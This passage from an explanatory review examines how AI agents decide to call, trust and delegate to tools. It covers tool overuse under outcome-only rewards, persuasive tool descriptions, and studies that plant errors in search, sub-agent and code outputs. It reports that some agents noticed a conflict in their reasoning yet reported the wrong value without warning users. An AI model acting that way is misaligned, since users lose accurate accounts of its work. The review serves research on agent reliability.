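| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 76.0% |

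Across all six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the weather tool was available. Flash-Lite didn't call the tool in at least nine in ten of its failures. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama called the tool in most trials, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its failures. Grok called the tool in 16% of trials and still answered every question correctly.

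Earlier use of the tool had mixed effects. In 1,056 cases, a model answered a question correctly without the tool but incorrectly once the tool was available. In the third condition, the models answered correctly again in 410 of these cases, but they answered incorrectly in 232 others where they had been correct in both earlier conditions. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be random.

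The models clearly had the knowledge, but a habit of calling tools explains only some of the failures. Several models seem to have treated the tool as a limit on what they should answer. When Paturi and colleagues added an instruction that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge, Llama's accuracy with the unneeded tool rose from 38.0% to 83.6%, and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 64.4%. But the instruction also reduced GPT-OSS 20B's use of tools on requests that needed them, from 94.4% to 72.4%.

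Zeng and colleagues found accuracy losses on easy maths problems. GPT-5.2 lost 4 points while making only one call per ten problems, so the mere presence of the tool may account for part of its loss.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning may explain why some models call a tool even when they know they don't need it. During training, a model attempts each problem several times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the most reward. An outcome-only reward depends on the final answer, not on how many tool calls the model made.

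Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, and a model solves a certain kind of problem 90% of the time alone and 91% with two calculator calls. The second row of rewards subtracts 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, as Zeng and colleagues did in a later experiment.

| | Working alone | Making two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Average reward, outcome only | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82 |
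| Average reward, with the charge | 0.80 | 0.91 × 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.73 |

Outcome-only training favours the two calls, even though they add only one percentage point to the chance of success. With the penalty for calls, they would have to raise that chance to about 95% to be worthwhile. The model can learn to make these calls without any false belief about itself, because outcome-only reward does not penalise them. If the calculator did not improve the chance of success, that reward would neither encourage nor discourage the calls.

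Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models this way on maths problems. On AIME problems, the 7B model went from an average of 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 10% to 40%. But most were not, because further training with the penalty on tool calls cut the average across three test sets from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, while accuracy fell by only about one point.

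Outcome-only training does not always increase tool calls. On the easy GSM8K problems, the 32B model's calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5 per problem after this training. For agents that use tools to examine images, *ToolVision* (2026) reports that outcome-only rewards discourage exploring tools, and *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) notes that such agents may rarely use tools by the end of training. The worked example suggests a reason: if an agent's early calls lower its chance of success, the same reward trains it to avoid them.

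Reward can also teach an agent to call tools in response to irrelevant features of a question. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions that benefit from web search and maths problems that benefit from Python. They added an irrelevant tag, resembling an entry in a web index, to the factual questions only. After training with a reward based only on outcomes, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K problems that carried the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. When the reward also subtracted 0.5 for every call that a judge model labelled unnecessary, the agent searched on 0.2% of the problems with or without the tag.

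The tag doesn't change the agent's ability to do the maths, so a stable underestimate of that ability can't explain the searches. But tags resembling computer code, which the researchers added to maths problems, led to few extra Python calls on factual questions. The researchers suggest that the agent formed the false association only for search because it had learned to use search well.

### How to separate the two accounts

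None of these studies changed the reward while tracking what the model knew about its own abilities. To do both, researchers could take one model and a fixed set of questions, measure how often the model answers each question correctly without tools, fit a probe that predicts whether it needs a tool, and ask it to estimate its chance of success. They would then train two copies of the model on the same problems, rewarding one only for the outcome and also penalizing the other for each tool call, and repeat all the measurements.

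The comparison should use only questions on which both copies' success rates without the tool stayed the same. If agents know when they need a tool but don't act on that knowledge, the copies should differ in how often they call it, while their probe results and stated estimates still agree. If agents call because they underrate themselves, the copy that calls more should also give itself a lower chance of success. The researchers would need to fit a new probe for each copy, since training can change how a model encodes the same information.

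A second experiment could keep the reward the same and change the model's belief about its own ability. Researchers could tell a model that it solves 98% of problems of a certain kind without a calculator. If the model had been underrating itself, it should then call the calculator less often on those problems. Its calls might also fall because it took the statement as a hint not to use the calculator, so the researchers should ask it to estimate its ability again and check whether its calls changed only when the estimate did. The preference training in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* can't show whether mistaken beliefs cause the extra calls, because it directly favoured answers with few calls and could have changed the model's behaviour without changing its beliefs.

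## When is it a mistake to pick the tool described as stronger?

Picking the tool described as stronger is a mistake only if the agent had reason to expect a better result, a lower price or less risk from another tool. Researchers often count it against an agent when praise or advertised power leads it to pick a tool, but in some of the experiments the agent had no such reason to prefer another.

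### The case for trusting the description

A tool's description is a form of testimony. The provider knows the tool and the agent does not, so the description is some evidence of what the tool can do. People routinely rely on testimony, but not blindly. Farrell and Rabin observe in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people weighed advice roughly as a statistician would, by reasoning about the adviser.

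Suppose two tools have the same price and risks, and their listings differ only in that one provider calls its tool world-class. If good tools carry such praise even slightly more often than bad ones, the praised tool is the better choice. If praise is unrelated to quality, an agent that always picks the praised tool does no worse on average than one that picks at random.

Picking the tool described as stronger is a mistake if bad tools are praised more than good ones, which is possible. *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) mentions anecdotal evidence that puffery, meaning boasts that nobody can verify, is most common among firms with a weak market position.

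### How much praise should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds that the praised tool is the better one are

odds after reading = odds before × (share of better tools that carry praise ÷ share of worse tools that carry praise).

Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the praised tool is the better one. If better and worse tools are praised equally often, the probability stays at 50%. If better tools are praised three times as often as worse ones, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If better tools are praised half as often, the probability falls to 33%, and the agent should pick the tool without praise.

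A lack of praise for the other tool can also be evidence. Suppose 60% of better tools and 20% of worse ones have praise in their listings. Praise for one tool then moves the odds that it is better from even to 3 to 1. If the other tool's listing has no praise, which is true of 80% of worse tools but only 40% of better ones, the odds double to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

An agent cannot tell the ratio from a listing, and the studies of praise described so far did not measure it. There is some reason to expect it to be close to 1. Wang argues that when praise is easy to write and gets a tool called more often, every provider does best to write it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls the result a pooling equilibrium, in which all types of sender give the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it. So picking a praised tool once may do no harm, but a general habit of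 picking praised tools does, because it gives the providers of bad tools a reason to copy the praise until it no longer carries any information.

### When a seller's claim is informative

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company thinks a job applicant, Sally, is equally likely to have high or low ability. It has a demanding job for a high-ability person and an undemanding one for a low-ability person. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job either way because it pays better, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, and the company should ignore her claim. A tool provider that earns a fee on every call, successful or not, has much the same incentive to claim high ability whether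 or not the claim is true.

Between these extremes, a speaker may want to exaggerate only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still communicate in broad grades, and that the listener does better as the two sides' interests converge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calculates how many grades are possible for a quality that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.01 too high, at most seven grades are possible. The maximum falls to four at 0.04 and to two at 0.12.

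A provider with a bias of 0.12 wants the agent to overestimate its tool's quality by that amount. The provider can say only "low" (below 0.26) or "high" (above it), and the agent responds with an estimate of 0.13 or 0.63. If the tool's quality is 0.25, the provider wants the agent to believe 0.37. That is slightly closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so the provider says "low", because "high" would oversell the tool by more than it wants. This restraint depends on overselling hurting the provider in some way, such as through complaints or refunds. A provider that profits from every extra call has no reason to limit its exaggeration to 0.12.

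The credibility of a claim about a tool also depends on whether it describes the tool's function or its quality. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) compares two claims about a stomach medicine. "Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs" is credible because the maker depends on repeat customers, so it has little reason to attract people with athlete's foot, whom the medicine wouldn't help. The claim that it is the "most soothing" remedy is uninformative because the maker of the least soothing one would have the same incentive to make it. In a tool listing, "translates German contracts" resembles the first claim and "world-class" resembles the second. The registry evidence roughly fits Nelson's argument, since Shi and colleagues found that few published tools advertised a function their code lacked.

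Nelson also argued that the fact that a product is advertised can be a good sign, partly because a firm whose product satisfies buyers gains more when they remember its name. This argument applies poorly to tool listings, because adding an adjective costs almost nothing and an agent that keeps no record of earlier calls cannot avoid a tool that worked badly before. Even repeated dealing may not keep sellers honest. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), it led language-model buyers to trade with better-informed sellers, but the sellers were often dishonest and the buyers did not punish them enough.

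Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that a seller who talks up one feature gives up the chance to talk up another, so the choice of feature is informative. If a provider advertises a translation tool as fast, an agent can reasonably infer that speed is its relative strength and accuracy may not be. General praise such as "world-class" involves no such trade-off unless the provider has several products. For example, a restaurant that boasts of the world's best hot dogs suggests that they are better than its hamburgers. Similarly, an agent that sees `convert_units` beside `advanced_convert_units` might take them for one provider's basic and premium versions, in which case "advanced" would be informative.

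Checkable claims, such as a 95% success rate, are different because a false one can have consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender for whom bigger lies have worse consequences, for instance because of audits. Nearly every sender still exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and discounts the claim, so it isn't systematically fooled. The receiver discounts honest claims too, so if every provider overstated its success rate by 10 points, one that truthfully wrote 85% would appear to have a rate of 75%. At the top of the scale, the best senders all make much the same claims, and the receiver can't tell them apart. An agent should therefore discount the 95% claim but not ignore it.

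Providers can also back a claim with money. Sobel gives the example of a firm that offers a warranty to show that its goods are high quality. If a provider charges 0.05 per call and pays out 0.25 whenever the tool fails (invented figures), it makes money, before running costs, only if the tool fails less than 20% of the time. A provider whose tool fails more often would therefore not copy the offer.

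### What four kinds of test can show

The experiments on tool choice fall into four groups, and picking the favoured tool is a clear mistake in only one of them.

| Test | When the pick is a mistake | What the pick shows about belief |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tools, one of them praised | Never, at equal price and risk | Very little: any belief from indifference to certainty fits |
| A praised tool that cannot do the job | Always, if the listing states the limit | The agent missed the limit, misjudged it or gave it too little weight |
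| A stronger tool with more risk or cost | When the extra chance of success is worth less than the extra risk and cost | How large a gain the agent expects, if its attitude to risk and cost is known |
| A stronger tool that is merely unnecessary | Never, if it works and costs no more | Very little |

Even when the tools are identical, researchers can learn what kind of text sways an agent. Wang found that adding made-up statistics and endorsements to a tool's sales language lowered its share of picks by only 2 percentage points across the models in the exploratory study. An agent that believed specific claims more readily than vague ones should have picked the tool more often, although GPT-5.4-mini already picked the tool with sales language alone 96% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

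The choice is most clearly a mistake when the agent picks a tool that cannot do the job. Even then, the agent may have misread the tool's limit rather than overestimated the tool. Only a comparison with versions that lack the praise, like Wang's, isolates the effect of praise. The mistake is milder when the chosen tool can do the job but does it less well, as when a user wants broad coverage and the agent picks a search tool that returns five results over one that returns ten.

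When the stronger tool carries extra risk or another drawback, the agent's choice reveals more, because the agent has to give something up to get that tool. But the choice alone still doesn't separate what the agent believes from what it cares about. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident in its diagnosis, or it may want to avoid burdening the patient. Over-privileged choices in ToolPrivBench are ambiguous in the same way.

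A capability mirage, a tool whose extra power the task doesn't need, is the hardest case to interpret. An agent that picks one may have noticed that the extra power is unnecessary and picked it anyway, since nothing in the listing counts against it. The success scores in Anand and Chattaraj's study don't show whether this choice did harm, because the tools return synthetic data and the judge assesses whether the agent completed the procedure, not whether the final fact is right. Adding a small surcharge to the mirage would improve the test, because an agent that kept choosing it would be paying for something the task didn't need.

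An agent that always takes the better bet will pick the praised tool every time, whether it puts the chance that this tool is better at 51% or at 99%. The share of picks in all four designs therefore doesn't show how likely the agent thinks the praised tool is to be better. Wang ran both main models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so each model's share of picks is roughly the proportion of prompts in which the praised tool came out ahead, by whatever margin. Asking a model how often it would pick each option doesn't solve the problem. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's stated choice probabilities differed from those its actual choices implied.

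### How to measure beliefs about tools

To find out what an agent believes about two tools, researchers could combine its stated estimates with its choices and with the tools' real performance:

1. Run both tools on the same kind of task and record how often each succeeds. About 200 tasks per tool would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 90%.
2. Show the agent both listings and ask for each tool's chance of success. Repeat this without the praise, and with the order swapped.
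3. In a fresh conversation, so that the stated numbers cannot influence the choice, have the agent pick a tool. State what a correct result is worth, and vary the price and risk of the praised tool.
4. Compare the stated chances with the real rates, and the choices with the stated chances.

Two studies of other decisions suggest that this could work, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments. They gave each model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They posed the same decision in equivalent ways. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the chance of winning is above 20%. The same 20% cut-off applies when a missed case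 is four times as bad as a false alarm, or when the prompt sets the cut-off directly.

For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case predicted most of the answers well, and the answer to one direct question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models answered less consistently and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the action as a bet. Researchers who vary a tool's price should therefore phrase the offer in more than one way. The models in this study did not choose between tools, so the result may not apply to such choices.

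The table shows how the measurement could distinguish between three hypothetical agents. Both tools actually succeed on 80% of tasks, a correct result is worth 1, and neither tool carries extra risk.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success, praised tool | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stated chance of success, plain tool | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Picks of the praised tool at equal prices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
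| Largest surcharge it accepts for the praised tool | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average loss per task at a surcharge of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

An experiment that gave both tools the same price would find no difference between these agents. Agent X overrates the praised tool by 10 points and acts on that belief. If X rates both tools at 0.80 once the praise is removed, the praise caused the error. Agent Y uses praise only to break ties, so its user loses nothing. Agent Z states accurate beliefs about the tools but pays for them as if it believed what X does.

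Z may believe, without stating it, that the praised tool is better, or it may favour praised tools for reasons unrelated to success. Raising the value of a correct result from 1 to 2 would help distinguish these explanations. If Z believes the praised tool has a 10-point advantage, that advantage would be worth 0.20, so Z should accept a surcharge of up to 0.20. If it still refuses to pay more than 0.10, its preference probably has little to do with how often the tool works.

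The same method can measure the effects of risk and list order. If the praised tool also carries an expected harm of 0.04, the largest surcharge X accepts should fall from 0.10 to 0.06. If it doesn't fall at all, X is ignoring the risk. If X accepts 0.13 when the praised tool is listed first and 0.07 when it is listed second, the wording accounts for 0.10 of the surcharge, and the tool's position adds or subtracts 0.03.

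Yamin and colleagues offer a further check for when the real success rates vary from task to task. If an agent's stated probability includes everything it knows about an outcome, also knowing its choice should not improve predictions of that outcome. They tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks with four model set-ups. In all 16 combinations, the choices contained some information that the stated probabilities lacked, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Applied to tools, the check could reveal an agent that is better at picking the tool that will work than its stated estimates imply. Passing the check would not prove that the estimates are sincere, because a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass, as Yamin and colleagues note.

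## Do agents lower their trust when a tool is wrong?

A mistaken first belief about a tool does limited harm if the agent corrects it after a few bad results. But the agent is rarely told that a result is wrong. It has to notice the error itself, either because the result contradicts what it knows or because it looks odd, and then revise its answer or its next choice of tool accordingly.

### Errors planted in three tools

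In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models notice errors in tool outputs. For each of three tools, they took a correct output and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results around a fixed wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
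- **Sub-agent.** Agents summarised documents by sending each one to a second language model, which returned five sentences and never the text itself. In the altered summaries, one main claim was false. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer network, said that the network uses convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems.

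The adoption rate is how often an agent repeats a tool's planted error in its final answer. The override rate is how often it does so on items it answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives averages across the 14 models, along with the lowest and highest adoption rates.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Range of adoption | Override rate |
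|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1–83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5–61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9–60.4% | 33.5% |

Being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a tool's errors. The four GPT models in the group solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but with the faulty executor, they gave its wrong number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Muse Glimmer 30B solved 93% unaided and gave the wrong number on only 4.7% of the problems it could solve.

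Most of the 14 models are small or built to be cheap, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models also often adopted the planted answer, in 49% to 59% of cases, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%. The samples are small (Claude Sonnet 5's true override rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%), and Yang and colleagues did not test these models with the other two tools.

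### Which errors agents reject

Agents rejected many errors, especially obvious ones. They adopted 56% of the executor's wrong numbers when the sign was right, but 15% when it was reversed. They adopted 13% of errors in addition and 57% of errors in logarithms, which are much harder to check at a glance. When search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time. That is much less than 68%, but still surprisingly often for such an obvious error.

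Prior knowledge also helped agents resist false claims. They adopted false claims for 24% of papers published before their training data ended, compared with 55% of papers published afterwards. But on search questions that a model could answer unaided, altered results led it to abandon its correct answer about equally often whether the answer never changes or changes fast. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

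Models also adopted fewer of the executor's plausible errors when they reasoned before answering. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 19% of them, compared with 38% for the non-reasoning version.

Errors can also compound. In another test, six models solved problems that required finding a literary fact and then using it in a calculation. They answered over 98% correctly when both tools worked, but only 20% to 26% when both returned plausible errors.

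### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Some agents apparently noticed a problem and repeated the error anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the final reasoning of six models in runs where the models had adopted a plausible error from a tool. When the tool was the code executor, the two Qwen models that reason before answering mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. But the smaller model never warned the user in these runs, and the larger one did in only 7%.

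These percentages exclude the runs in which the same models rejected the error, about four in five runs for the larger Qwen model. The researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. Doubts were much rarer in the GPT models' reasoning, but OpenAI releases only summaries of it, so some may be missing.

Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error also included a warning to the user about the tool. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

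Most models also made more tool calls when the tools returned wrong results, particularly with the code executor. The extra calls may have made matters worse, because the executor multiplied every output for a given problem by the same factor. An agent that ran its program again would get the same wrong number and could take it as confirmation. It would have learned more from a calculation with an obvious answer, such as 2 + 2, because that output would also have been wrong.

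Agents that reject a number in their reasoning and then report it may be treating the tool's output as the answer the user asked for. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when they came from the executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. However, the executor's prompt told agents to use it, so some of them may have been following instructions. Agents adopted search results and summaries at similar rates whether the tool or the user supplied them.

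### Agents that repeat a classifier's answer

A graph neural network classifies items using both their content and the links between them. For example, it can predict the subject of a scientific paper by combining features of the paper's text with those of the papers connected to it by citations.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a network of this kind as a tool for sorting papers into 40 subjects. They divided the papers into three groups by how many of a paper's neighbours (the papers it cites or that cite it) shared its subject. Across the three groups, the Qwen2.5-7B agent's answers matched the network's predictions 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, although the network was right on only 30% to 71% of papers. The agent could also request a score meant to flag predictions likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made a single call and took the label.

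Agreement with the network rose with model size, from 0.60 for the 1.5B model to 0.97 for the 3B and 0.98 for the 7B. Wang and Vemuri conclude that more capable models defer more. But nearly all of the rise is between the 1.5B and 3B models, both very small, and the 1.5B model's disagreements didn't reflect good judgment, since its accuracy was 12 to 28 points below the network's.

Wang and Vemuri also argue that the agent left a better tool unused, a simple lookup that lists the known subjects of a paper's neighbours. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the 7B agent was right 81% of the time with the lookup and 71% with the network. However, they tested the two tools in separate conditions, so no agent had both. The results show that the agent lost accuracy by deferring to the network, but not that an agent with both tools would have ignored the lookup.

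It is also hard to tell when an agent should have distrusted the network. The researchers tried using the lookup whenever the neighbours' known subjects agreed closely enough. This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the group where neighbours mostly shared the paper's subject, but lowered it from 29% to 18% in the group where few did. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. Choosing the best available answer with hindsight would have given 65.6%, but policies based on four signals available at the time, including the network's confidence, recovered at most about a third of that gain. Part of the remaining gain is probably luck, because choosing with hindsight also counts guesses that happened to be right.

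The agents were instructed to consult tools before answering, which encouraged them to defer. They were also all small Qwen2.5 models. Without any graph tool, the 7B agent was right on 16%, 20% and 42% of papers in the three groups, compared with 30%, 44% and 71% for the network. Copying the network was therefore sensible for this agent, even though it meant copying many mistakes.

### When deferring is the better choice

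People give agents tools to supply what the models lack, so some deference is exactly what they want. Suppose that an agent and a tool disagree, that the agent is right with probability s and the tool with probability t, and that their errors are independent. The odds that the tool is the one that is right are

t × (1 − s) to s × (1 − t).

If an agent gets 90% of problems right (s = 0.90) and its tool gets 99% right (t = 0.99), the odds are 0.099 to 0.009, or 11 to 1, in the tool's favour when their answers differ, so the agent should still accept the tool's answer. If that answer looks odd enough to lower t to 0.50 for that problem, the odds become 9 to 1 in the agent's favour.

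The override rate counts only items that the model usually gets right without the tool. When an agent adopts a wrong return on one of these items, it usually replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. This weakens the part of the defence that says the agent would have been wrong anyway.

But the agent doesn't know which items those are, and the researchers made the tool much less reliable than an agent would expect. An agent can therefore have a high override rate even if its level of trust would be right for an ordinary tool. Some of the "known" answers may also be lucky guesses. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models four-choice questions about long documents that the models had not read, along with a sub-agent's report on each document. The override rate was 91.9%, but without the report the models had answered only 40% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.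 It was therefore reasonable for them to trust a report from a sub-agent that had read the document.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how bad a tool must be before an agent is better off without it. GPT-5.4-nano solves 93.6% of the arithmetic problems alone and 99.7% with a working executor. It adopts 60.4% of plausible errors, so its accuracy with a faulty executor is at most 39.6%. If the executor returns such errors on a share q of problems, then ignoring the cost of calls, using it is worthwhile only when

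99.7 × (1 − q) + 39.6 × q > 93.6,

which requires q to be below about 10%. An ordinary code executor misreports its output far less often than that. For GPT-5.4-mini and web search, the same calculation gives a limit of about 41%, because the model knows fewer of the answers and gains more from searching. Deferring to these tools pays as long as they are mostly sound, so the harm comes from deferring just as readily to one that isn't.

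### Search and code affect confidence differently

An agent is more likely to catch a tool's errors if bad results make it less confident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that whether they do may depend on the kind of tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a prompt to use one, and after reinforcement learning to use one. The table shows the model's average confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

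| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often returns an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

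That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The search questions were about facts and the code problems were about maths, so the difference may come partly from the tasks. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, which gave it good reason to be less sure. But lower accuracy can't explain the results after training, when accuracy rose to 77% and confidence in wrong answers still fell. Even then, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.89, so code made it only slightly less overconfident.

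Error messages also help only with errors that produce them. In the overreliance study, the executor ran each program successfully but returned a wrong number. An agent used to relying on error messages would miss this kind of fault.

### Tools that keep failing

One wrong result may be bad luck, but several in a row should make an agent trust the tool less. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared agents that received reliable search results, misleading ones or no evidence. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer.

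| Model | Sound results | No evidence | Misleading results throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did much worse with persistently misleading search results than with no results. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1. A small test with a calculator showed the same pattern as the table. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of problems with a working calculator, 52% without one and 14% with one that gave wrong values.

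These scores overstate how much the agents believed what they read. When the results were misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out. Sounding doubtful didn't help Qwen2.5-7B, which failed more often when its first step contained more hedging.

Distrusting a tool also helps only if the agent has a better source for the answer. Zhang and colleagues added a check that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check rejected nearly all the misleading results, but the model's answers improved only a little because it often didn't know the answer itself.

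*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found that agents kept using a search tool whose results they called useless. It also tested four models with a working backup, which the prompt described as slower and costlier and suggested for when the main search wasn't useful. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to the backup at the first useless result. By the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched to it on 49% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on only 17%.

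None of the four agents became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated. To separate the effect of evidence from that of time, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step by agents that had seen only useless results and by agents that had also seen a useful one. An agent that adjusts its trust should switch more often in the first case, but these agents hardly did. Losing count can't fully explain such behaviour. In the version without a backup, the researchers showed three smaller models a running count of useless results, and the models still didn't base their decision to stop searching on it.

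### Learning from a tool's record

Agents use evidence about reliability much better when they receive it as a summary. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave 11 recent models a log of two tools' past runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The models also learned that the better tool had just failed, and had to name the tool they would call next.

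If a tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 85.0% to 84.6%, so it should barely affect how much an agent trusts the tool. The models mostly behaved this way. When they also had an irrelevant note in memory, they chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time.

But many agents write lessons after each run and read them before the next. When the note was a lesson that the same model had written about the chance failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, even though the lesson contained no new evidence. This may be partly because the instructions for writing the lesson asked for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures" after a failure, which implies that something needs fixing.

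Some of these choices are defensible. When the log didn't state that failures were independent, a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken, and the effect was about four times as large in those cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models showed the effect clearly, while the three Claude and two GPT models showed little or none. Similarly, agents in ToolPrivBench often abandoned a sound narrow tool after a lost connection.

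Agents can lower their trust too much after a visible failure and too little after a plausible wrong answer. Developers can instead keep a record of each tool's successes and failures outside the model, as *RATED* (2026) does with a system that learns from whether each call succeeded. Someone or something must still judge success, because a plausible wrong answer looks just like a right one.

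## How agents judge other models and people

An agent that hands work to another model or a person has to compare that helper's ability with its own. If the helper is free and safe, delegating is worthwhile whenever the helper is more likely to succeed than the agent. The agent can misjudge its own ability or the helper's, and it may also rely on a name or label instead of evidence.

### A delegation game

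Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this comparison with a game. For each hard question, a model either answered or passed the question to a teammate, and tried to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt showed 50 earlier questions with the model's own ungraded answers and a mark for whether the teammate was right. It did not state either player's accuracy, so the model had to estimate the teammate's accuracy from the marks and judge how likely it was to know each answer itself.

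If the teammate is right with probability t on every question, an ideal model answers when its own chance of being right is above t and delegates otherwise. Suppose t is 60%, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Always answering and always delegating both give 60% correct. Answering the half it is better at and delegating the rest gives (90% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 75%.

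Most teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat its better member on any set of questions, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

The models' uncertainty only weakly influenced their choices. Ackerman recorded whether each model got a question right in an earlier test, then correlated this with its decision to answer, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Being right earlier is a rough proxy for confidence, since a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Some models also return the probabilities behind their answers, and uncertainty measured that way had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the best model's decisions.

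Visible features of the question often had as much influence, and some models drew the wrong conclusions from them. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they did use its record. But some were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered all 50 questions correctly. Ackerman measured this general bias as

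A × t − D × (1 − t),

where A is the share of questions that the model answered in the game but had got wrong earlier, and D is the share that it delegated but had got right. A positive score indicates too little delegation. The four OpenAI models were significantly biased towards answering in all but one of their tests, while Grok 3 was biased towards delegating. The score is imperfect, because a model that rightly answers everything when its teammate is worse also scores above zero. That can't explain a reluctance to use a perfect teammate, though.

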